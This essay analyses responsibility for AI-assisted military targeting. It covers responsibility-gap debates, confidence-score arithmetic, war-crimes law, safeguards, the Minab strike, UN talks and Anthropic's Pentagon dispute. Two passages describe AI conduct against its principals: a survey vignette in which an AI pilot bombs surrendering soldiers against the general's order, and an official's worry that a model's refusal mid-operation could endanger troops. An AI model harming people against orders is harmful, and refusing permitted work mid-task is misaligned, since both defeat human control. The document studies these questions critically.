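Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that commanders have enough control to be responsible even when a weapon picks its own targets. On his account, people control an outcome if it would happen in all relevantly similar situations where they gave a certain order, and would not happen if they didn't. A commander who sends out an autonomous drone doesn't control whether it bombs a particular truck, since it might have picked another. But the commander does control whether anyone faces the risk of being bombed, and can be responsible for imposing that risk.

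In one of Himmelreich's examples, a killer starts a machine that randomly kills one of two victims. The killer can't control which one dies, but that is no excuse. Himmelreich admits that the killer has bad intentions and the commander may not, so he adds a case in which a mountain rescue chief sends rangers to save an injured climber. The rescue fails, and the climber and a ranger die. The chief must answer for the decision but may not deserve blame. This is a good comparison for a commander who takes a justified risk, although the ranger chose a dangerous job and people inside a clinic did not.

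Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to say when one occurs. He argues that there is no gap when people cause harm through malice or carelessness, because they are then to blame however independently the machine behaved. An engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate its risks is responsible for the people it injures. That leaves only cases in which everyone took proper care, and Königs doubts that these are very worrying. People would still have a reason to be careful, since they would be blamed for carelessness. He also thinks saving a single life matters more than showing respect by giving up autonomous weapons.

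Champagne replies in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that calling something a responsibility gap already implies that it matters. This dispute is mostly about wording. Whatever the situation is called, the families of people killed in a careful but mistaken strike may want someone to blame even if nobody deserves it.

Other critics deny that there is a gap. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that some harms are simply blameless, and that any blame that is due falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real question is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, also rejects the assumption that technology creates such a gap. Kiener (2025) goes further and argues that AI makes many people responsible rather than too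 few. Patrick Taylor Smith, in the collection *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations* (2023), proposes that responsibility for what AI does can be collective. His proposal fits the clinic strike, to which the contractor, vendor and officers each contributed, but a military could also use collective responsibility to avoid examining what each of them did.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high standing accept a "blank check" of responsibility in advance. Somebody would then have to answer for each death, but that wouldn't make the person blameworthy. Punishing them for something they couldn't have prevented would be the injustice that Sparrow wanted to avoid.

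Some of these disagreements arise because people expect different things from responsibility. As Kneer and Christen recount, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four possible gaps:

| Gap | What it would mean for the strike on the clinic |
|---|---|
| Culpability | Nobody deserves blame or legal liability for the deaths |
| Moral accountability | Nobody can explain why the software and its users chose the clinic |
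| Public accountability | Citizens can't get an explanation from the government |
| Active responsibility | The people involved didn't know or care enough about their duties beforehand |

A military can close one of these gaps without closing the others. The Pentagon's silence about Minab leaves the public accountability gap open, regardless of what its investigators have learned.

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, sees some value in responsibility gaps. When every option involves a serious moral loss, leaving the choice to a machine could spare people the heavy burden of making it. This seems more attractive for a hospital that has too few ventilators than for an army choosing targets. The hospital can't avoid the choice, but an army often can, and officers who dread killing the wrong people have a good reason to check the target again.

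### Whom people blame

Kneer and Christen tested how ordinary people assign responsibility in a case much like Sparrow's. They recruited 398 people online and analyzed the answers of 307: 103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. Everyone read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory and a pilot who instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. The pilot was an experienced human for some participants and an AI for others. Participants rated the moral responsibility of the pilot and the general from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

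People considered the bombing about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an AI. They held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, but its average rating was still above the middle of the scale overall. They held the general more responsible for sending the AI, by about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations in each country. The average for pilot and general together hardly changed, so people moved some of the blame from the pilot to the general and didn't see a gap in responsibility.

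People still put much of the blame on the AI, although philosophers broadly agree that machines don't deserve it. Kneer and Christen warn that people with bad motives could exploit this tendency to avoid blame. Their results come from a single story in which the pilot knowingly commits a crime and the general never approves the target. People might judge a general much more harshly for signing an order because of a mistaken score.

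### A thousand strikes at 97%

Suppose a commander approves 1,000 strikes, and careful tests have shown that each target has a 97% chance of being military. About 30 strikes will hit something else. If the errors are independent, the number will probably be between 20 and 40, and the chance of no errors is about one in 17 trillion. The commander knows this, and one of the wrong strikes kills a pharmacist.

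The commander approved the strike that killed her, so the control condition is met. The knowledge condition is harder to apply, because the 97% confidence figure can be a reason to excuse the commander for being wrong about her building, but it also shows that the commander foresaw deaths like hers.

Foreseeing deaths isn't enough to make someone blameworthy, since anyone who builds a highway foresees them. By the threshold formula, 97% confidence is enough for a strike unless a wrong strike is more than about 32 times as bad as a correct one is good. To avoid blame, the commander must also have had no reasonable way to reduce the errors. If a few days of checking would have caught 20 of the 30 mistakes without much military disadvantage, the commander is to blame for skipping it. The check would have had a two-in-three chance of saving the pharmacist. Nobody may ever know whether it would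 have, but her family can fairly say that the commander exposed her to a needless risk.

That failure is worse because the list is long. A commander with one target would have to delay the strike for a check that removed part of a 3% risk, while the commander with 1,000 targets could expect the same kind of check to prevent 20 wrongful attacks.

If no such check was possible and every strike was worth its risk, the commander is answerable but probably not blameworthy. This case is the best candidate for a responsibility gap, though one could also call it a tragic accident that somebody knowingly risked. The commander still owes the dead woman's family an explanation. "Our software was 97% sure" would be a poor one, because it doesn't explain why the target was worth a 3% risk of killing her.

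Filler argues that a commander who rejects software that could reasonably reduce civilian harm may also have "dirty hands", meaning guilt for a wrong that comes with a hard choice. If the staff would be right only 90% of the time without the software, the same 1,000 strikes would include about 100 mistakes instead of 30. But faster software also allows more strikes, which can cancel that gain.

Suppose the vendor claimed 97% but knew the true figure was 80%. About 200 of 1,000 strikes will then be wrong. If the commander would have refused to attack at 80%, the lie contributed to all 200. If the commander would have attacked anyway, the lie may have made no difference to the deaths, though the vendor would still be to blame for lying. The commander has a good excuse at first, because the tests looked sound, but the excuse weakens as results come in. If the true figure were 97%, ten or more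 of the first 50 strikes would be wrong only about once in 500,000 times. A commander who sees reports of ten wrong strikes in the first 50 and continues can no longer use the lie as an excuse.

Königs's argument applies most clearly when the commander knows that nobody has tested the 97% figure. The staff could have started by testing the system on 50 listed buildings whose use they already knew. A system that was right only 80% of the time would have less than a 1% chance of getting at least 47 of them right. If the untested figure happens to be accurate, about 30 strikes will be wrong, just as in the original case. But the commander is more blameworthy than in that case, because the risk could have been anything and the commander didn't try to find out. If a superior had instead assured the commander that the tests were done, much of the blame would move to the superior.

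### Recklessness and war crimes

Criminal lawyers distinguish intent to harm from recklessness and negligence. People are reckless if they consciously take a substantial and unjustified risk, and negligent if they fail to notice a risk they should have noticed. A commander who relies on an accurate confidence figure of 97% consciously takes a risk, so the case depends on whether that risk was justified. If the figure is false but the commander honestly believes it, the commander isn't aware of the real risk and so isn't reckless. A commander who knows that nobody tested the figure may well be reckless, while one who never wondered whether it had been tested is probably only negligent.

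That distinction could give commanders a reason not to ask questions. Many legal systems limit the problem by treating people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it.

International courts have disagreed about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime conviction. In 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, in the case of Stanislav Galić, that someone who recklessly attacks civilians can be guilty of a war crime. The UN mission relied on recklessness in its finding about Minab. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge. Under the statute, a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which the court's judges have interpreted as virtual certainty.

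The thousand strikes don't fit this test well. The commander is virtually certain that some strikes will hit civilians, but the chance for any one strike is only 3%. A prosecutor would normally have to prove that the commander intentionally directed a particular attack at civilians, and the commander can reply that each attack was aimed at something believed to be military. This defense would probably succeed, for the same reason that a builder who knows some workers will die digging a long tunnel has not murdered them. It would be much weaker if the commander had approved targets with a 40% chance of being military.

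In October 2015 an American gunship killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after its crew mistook the hospital for a building the Taliban had seized. The Pentagon disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, explaining that the term "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts. American military law also punishes some negligent killings and neglect of duty, so someone who has committed no war crime could still face charges.

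### Command responsibility

A superior who didn't approve the strike can still be guilty under Article 28 of the Rome Statute. For a military commander, a prosecutor must prove that:

1. Forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime.
2. The commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing it or about to.
3. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, stop it or report it to the proper authorities.
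4. The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

"Should have known" is a lower standard than the statute's usual one, and scores could help a prosecutor meet it. If a general receives a report that only 80% of the people on a target list are fighters and that reviewers spend 20 seconds on each name, it will be hard for the general to claim that nothing suggested a problem. For a civilian superior, such as a defense minister, the prosecutor must prove that the superior knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them.

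The rule requires an underlying crime, which limits it severely. Software can't commit a crime, so a false label is not enough. If the analyst, lawyer and commander all made honest mistakes, there may be no crime for their superior to have prevented, even if the superior had pushed them to work too fast. US Army regulations make commanders responsible for "everything their command does or fails to do", as Himmelreich notes, but that only allows the Army to relieve a general, not a criminal court to convict one. The United States hasn't joined the International Criminal Court, which can generally try Americans only for crimes on the territory of a state that accepts its jurisdiction.

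### State responsibility

A state can be responsible for a death even if no individual is guilty. The conduct only has to be attributable to the state and break one of its international obligations. Attribution is easy, because a 1907 Hague convention, which the United States has joined, makes a state responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do. This holds whether an officer or a program first proposed the target, and even if a private company wrote the program.

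Proving a breach is harder. The attacker had to do everything feasible to verify the target, so a government that acted on an untested 97% confidence number would have a weak defense. A government that believed a vendor's lie would have to show that its own testing was adequate. If the 97% was accurate and the staff made every feasible check, many lawyers would say that the government made a reasonable mistake and broke no rule. The pharmacist's family would then have no right to compensation, although the government could still pay them. Matthias points out that societies often share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, through taxes and insurance.

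Even a family with a strong case may find no court that can hear it. The law that lets people sue the US government for negligence excludes claims that arise abroad or from combat in wartime. Governments can bring claims against each other, but the International Court of Justice can hear them only if both sides have consented. Iran took the United States to that court over the airliner the Vincennes shot down, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal responsibility.

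## Safeguards and the evidence that they work

Courts and compensation come too late to protect the people hit by a strike, so engineers, officers and diplomats have proposed many ways to keep a bad confidence number from leading to one. Researchers have tested few of these safeguards on targeting staff, and much of the case for them rests on experiments with volunteers and on arithmetic.

### Better numbers

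Testing calibration on operational data would show whether scores that passed a laboratory test are still accurate in the current war. Engineers would take a sample of recent cases, including buildings that nobody attacked, and have people who hadn't seen the scores find out what each building was. They would then check the scores against the findings separately for each region, season and type of target.

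Maven's record shows why the separate checks matter. Military Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In difficult conditions such as bad weather, its accuracy fell below 30%. The software has probably improved a lot since then. If, for example, a fifth of the images in that data came from difficult conditions, Maven was right about 68% of the time in the rest. Anyone who relied on the 60% average would have slightly underestimated its accuracy in good conditions and overestimated it by at least a factor of two in difficult ones.

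Better calibration may not change what analysts do, since Nizri and colleagues found that people's choices followed calibrated forecasts barely more closely than uncalibrated ones. It should help more when software applies a threshold, because a program that hides every building scored below 0.8 does so whatever analysts think of the score.

Showing a range addresses false precision. If the software was right about 47 of 50 test buildings with similar scores, its true accuracy for such buildings is probably between about 84% and 98%. At 84%, a strike is justified only if the harm of a wrong strike would be at most about five times the benefit of a correct one. At 98%, the limit is 49 times. A commander who sees the range knows that the decision may depend on whether the true accuracy is closer to 84% or 98%. However, the range accounts only for the small number of test cases, not for mistakes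 by the people who labeled the images, such as marking clinics as military.

Displaying the age of the data would have given the Minab planners a reason to look again, but officials reportedly ignored alerts about old records. An expiry date would be harder to ignore. If nobody had confirmed a target within 90 days, say, the software would take it off the list until somebody did.

The software could also abstain, giving no label when it is too unsure. Suppose it sorts 1,000 buildings and gets 100 wrong, and 60 of those mistakes are among the 200 buildings it is least sure of. If it abstains on those 200, only 5% of its other labels are wrong. But the software was right about 140 of the 200, or 70%, and if rushed analysts do no better, the total number of mistakes stays at 100. Abstaining helps if the analysts use the time they save to study the hard cases, or if they leave unclear buildings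 alone, but it does not prevent mistakes the software is confident about.

Changes to how people receive AI advice have a mixed record. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people followed good advice and rejected bad advice. The changes helped in seven studies, made things worse in five and had no clear effect in six. The studies tested different changes and the counts can overlap, so they don't give a success rate for any one safeguard. Twenty of the studies used novices.

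### Changing how analysts work

An analyst who sees a confidence score of 0.94 before studying the image may anchor on it. One remedy is to hide the score until the analyst has recorded a judgment. This doesn't stop people from deferring to the AI afterward. Holbrook's players answered first and still changed more than half of their answers when the robot disagreed. In 20 of the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people decided in stages, which normally means answering before seeing the advice. Much of the overreliance in this research therefore happened with the safeguard already in place.

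The analyst's first answer is still worth recording because it shows where the analyst and the software disagree. Suppose again that the analyst is right 70% of the time, the software is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 34% of the buildings (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7). Those buildings include 70% of the software's mistakes, because the analyst gets 70% of them right. A second reviewer could catch most of the software's mistakes by checking only the disagreements, about a third of the buildings. If the analyst sees the score first and agrees out of habit, the second reviewer won't know which buildings to check.

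Enforced pauses, such as disabling the approval button for 30 seconds, are meant to prevent hasty approval. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested a pause in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with designs that made people answer first or ask for the AI's advice. As a group, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than ordinary explanations did, but people tended to dislike the ones that worked best. The task was choosing ingredients for meals, so the study is only modest support for using pauses in targeting. A pause also helps little if the analyst has no new information to examine.

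Training people to disagree with the software might reduce deference. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians, though the researchers couldn't prove that training was the reason. Analysts also need mistakes to practice on, and they see few when the software is accurate. Airports deal with this by adding fake images of weapons to the X-rays that screeners see. A targeting staff could give known clinics high scores and plant them among the real cases, then remove them before anyone could order a strike. Analysts would get the prompt feedback that helped Li and Steyvers' participants learn. If reviewers approved 18 of 20 planted clinics, the commander would learn that human review was catching only about a tenth of such mistakes.

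A limit on cases per hour would rule out 20-second reviews. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the Iran war, or about 342 a day. Reviewing each target for half an hour would take 171 hours of work a day, which 22 people could do in eight-hour shifts. The first day's 1,000 targets would have needed 500 hours, but staff could have done most of that work before the war. So with enough reviewers, a limit need not have slowed the campaign. The limit could still fail if reviewers kept a folder open for half an hour without properly checking it, but the planted clinics would help reveal this.

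### A second check

In the imaginary city, 36% of the people the army's system flagged were fighters. If a second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, 91% of the people flagged by both would be fighters. The second flag would multiply the odds that a person is a fighter by 0.90 / 0.05, or 18, raising them from about 0.56 to about 10.

If the second check reads the same faulty database, it will repeat the first check's answers. It then adds no information, and the list stays 36% correct. Real checks usually fall somewhere in between:

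| How often the second check merely repeats the first | Fighters left on the list | Civilians left on the list | Precision of the target list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 24,300 | 2,425 | 91% |
| In one case in ten | 24,570 | 7,033 | 78% |
| In half of cases | 25,650 | 25,463 | 50% |
| Always | 27,000 | 48,500 | 36% |

Copying the first answer in even one case in ten nearly triples the number of civilians on the list. An officer would see two approvals beside every name in all four rows, so he or she couldn't tell from the approvals alone which row applied.

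The New York Times (2026) reported that Central Command officers created the target coordinates at Minab from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Anyone who checked the coordinates against the agency's records would have found a match.

The normal process did allow for a more independent check by software. According to Albergotti's sources, reviewers who noticed an anomaly would ask for computer vision to compare satellite images of the site. But because this check started only after a reviewer noticed an anomaly, it couldn't catch any that reviewers missed.

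People's reports can also share a mistake. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. If the snipers and gunners knew about the intercepts, they may have expected to see an enemy, which would make the three reports much weaker evidence than three independent ones. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions between sensors might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting machines make the decision.

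### Changes to Maven after Minab

Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarizes a September 2026 Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more public information, and Central Command has strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

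These changes address the right failure because they bring in evidence from outside the old database. But Maven can't correct that database, so a wrong label can remain there and mislead anyone who uses the database without Maven's new checks. Some defense officials and outside experts still worry that old intelligence will lead to deadly mistakes.

The benefit also depends on whether reviewers keep checking the labels themselves. Suppose a list has ten wrong labels and reviewers used to catch five, leaving five mistakes. If a new check catches eight and reviewers still catch half of the rest, one mistake remains. If reviewers stop looking, two remain, which is still fewer than before. But if the check catches only four and reviewers stop looking, six remain, which is worse than having no new check. The Pentagon hasn't published the figures that would show which of these cases is closest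 to what happens in practice.

### When checking costs lives

Slower review can also kill people. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the American AI policy group ARI, accepts that there is a serious case for AI in military systems because it processes information faster than any human team, which can let a military act before its enemy does. Joseph Votel, a retired general who once led Central Command, told Task & Purpose that, for a similar reason, he favors using AI to help select targets.

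Suppose there is a 10% chance that a suspected launcher site is really a clinic with 50 people inside. A half-hour check would cut the chance of striking a clinic to 2%, which saves four lives on average (0.08 × 50). If there is a 30% chance that a launcher will fire from the site in that half hour and kill ten people, waiting loses three lives on average, fewer than the check saves. If the chance is 50%, waiting loses five, and the strike should go ahead without the check. A fixed half-hour rule would therefore sometimes do harm. Commanders need an exception for urgent targets, though it would rarely apply to a building that has stood in the same place for decades. They should have to record why each target was urgent, or the exception could become routine.

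AI can also make checking faster, and machines sometimes catch human mistakes. The Vincennes' combat system would have done so if the crew had relied on its data. The best use of AI may be to look for reasons not to strike, since a false alarm from such a check usually leads only to a second look.

### People with names

Requiring the person who approves a strike to be named and to give written reasons is meant to counter diffusion of responsibility. The best evidence that this works is indirect. In a flight simulator, people who had to justify themselves made fewer automation-bias errors. Ramos's case shows that an officer can accept responsibility even when every report supported the decision. He immediately told his commander that he himself had made the decision to fire, but accepting responsibility didn't prevent the mistake.

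Nobody has publicly named the person who approved the Minab target. Amnesty International USA criticized Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for shifting blame to an unnamed "human" who makes the final decisions. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had not yet published its inquiry. The military may know who approved the target, but the families have no one to question while the name stays secret.

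A named person responsible for the threshold would answer for the cases the software flags or hides. Before lowering the threshold, that person would have to sign for the number of additional civilians the software is expected to flag. The cheating experiments make it plausible that this would restrain people, though their participants were not choosing targets.

Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that in British targeting a legal adviser considers whether a strike would comply with international law, while a policy adviser considers whether it should happen. The second check is a useful safeguard because a lawful strike might still turn local people against the force that needs their help. A policy adviser wouldn't catch a wrong label, but might ask why an old naval building was worth striking. Summers wants allied governments to agree on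 which judgments should stay human before they fully integrate AI systems.

Civilian-harm staff can look for people whom the rest of the process overlooks. According to Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, the American program launched in 2022 called for mapping civilians in real time and analyzing risks more deeply before an attack. Current and former officials told Allam that the program would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm if the Trump administration hadn't ended it in 2025. They knew the program well, but some may have had an interest in defending it, and their judgment isn't a measurement of lives saved.

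Inquiries after strikes should show whether these safeguards work, provided that they address the right question. The Libertarian Institute's *CENTCOM ‘Locked Down’ Investigation Into Strikes on Iranian School* (2026), citing CNN, reports that the Minab strike went through only part of the standard review. The after-battle assessment covered only whether the missiles had hit and destroyed the intended target, a standard the strike met. A separate inquiry did interview soldiers involved, but other units can't learn from its findings without seeing them.

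Outsiders can establish a lot about a strike without access to the site. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes how its researchers spent months going through open-source information and published the names and ages of the dead.

A military could learn from near misses with less harm than from actual accidents. The Senate Armed Services Committee has approved a text that would create a repository for AI failures, unintended behavior and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The false report about the Chinese ship would belong in it. But staff will report near misses only if they don't expect to be punished for them, so a repository might work best if it were separate from the disciplinary process.

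### Readings of "meaningful human control"

Many governments and campaigners want a rule that keeps weapons under "meaningful human control", but they don't agree on what this requires. On the weakest reading, a person must approve each strike, which even a 20-second review would satisfy. A stronger reading also requires that person to have the information, time and authority to refuse.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a broader account in 2018. It requires the whole system to respond to the relevant human reasons, such as the reason to spare a school. The outcome must also be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for its effects. The process at Minab failed the first condition because evidence of a school never reached the people planning the strike.

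Witnesses at a congressional hearing on September 16, 2026, testified that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio. The experiments on deference support them if human control means only that a person must approve the decision, since a person can approve a strike without contributing any judgment.

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, instead requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every strike. That flexibility makes sense for a ship that has seconds to stop a missile, but it also leaves the Pentagon to decide what is appropriate.

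A stricter directive might have made no difference at Minab, because the directive governs weapons and Maven is a decision-support system. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive doesn't cover the use of AI or specific ways of testing it. President Trump has ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, and some Democrats in Congress fear that the administration wants to weaken safety rules and human input.

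*Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI* describes a bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand that goes further. Senior defense officials would have to approve "high-consequence" uses of AI, including lethal targeting, and notify Congress. The bill could cover Maven, but officials who approved the whole system once wouldn't be checking any particular building.

### The UN weapons talks

International talks have also concentrated on autonomous weapons. On September 4, 2026, a group of government experts under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a description of them. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the description covers combinations of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

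If an analyst's click counts as intervention, a rule based on this description would not cover most systems that give people confidence scores. But the words "capable of" could extend the rule to some of them. EJIL: Talk! points out that sensors and analytical software might count as parts of an autonomous weapon merely because they can feed information to one. A military might then have to review such software as it would a new weapon.

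The experts' text became weaker in other ways. An earlier draft proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to ThePrint. The Korean magazine 한겨레21 reports that the text later lost wording on human control and protection (*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나*, 2026). Human Rights Watch still considered the result a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). The Red Cross wanted any treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly (ICRC, 2026).

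The convention's 128 member states met in Geneva in November to decide whether to start those negotiations. They act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how a proposal for a binding protocol by 2028, backed by a clear majority, was weakened over the last days of the meeting. By two o'clock on the final morning, the proposal was only to "negotiate" an "instrument" that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia still objected. An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

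The experts now have until the end of 2028 to draft the instrument, and states will decide afterward whether it is binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States favored voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the compromise a "significant step forward".

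Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, points out that treaty supporters could also call a negotiating conference without consensus if a majority of the convention's members (65 states) agreed. The coalition counts 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to one, though some may not be members or may be unwilling to go ahead without the major powers. A treaty would not bind the United States and Russia if they refused to join it.

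### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to limit how a military uses its software. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon insisted on the right to use it for any lawful purpose. After talks failed, Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred contractors from using its products in military work.

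Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said he had worried that a software failure or a refusal by the model could leave troops in danger during an operation. This is a fair objection to a restriction that takes effect without warning during a fight, but it is weaker against a limit written into a contract, because commanders can plan around it.

But contract limits are hard for a supplier to enforce. According to Amnesty International USA, Amodei said he didn't know whether or how the military had used Anthropic's software to choose targets in Iran. A government can also find another supplier, and the Pentagon soon reached a deal with OpenAI. The military was still using Claude in the Iran war in March. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would not have kept Claude out of targeting there, because it was part of a system whose recommendations went to a person for approval.
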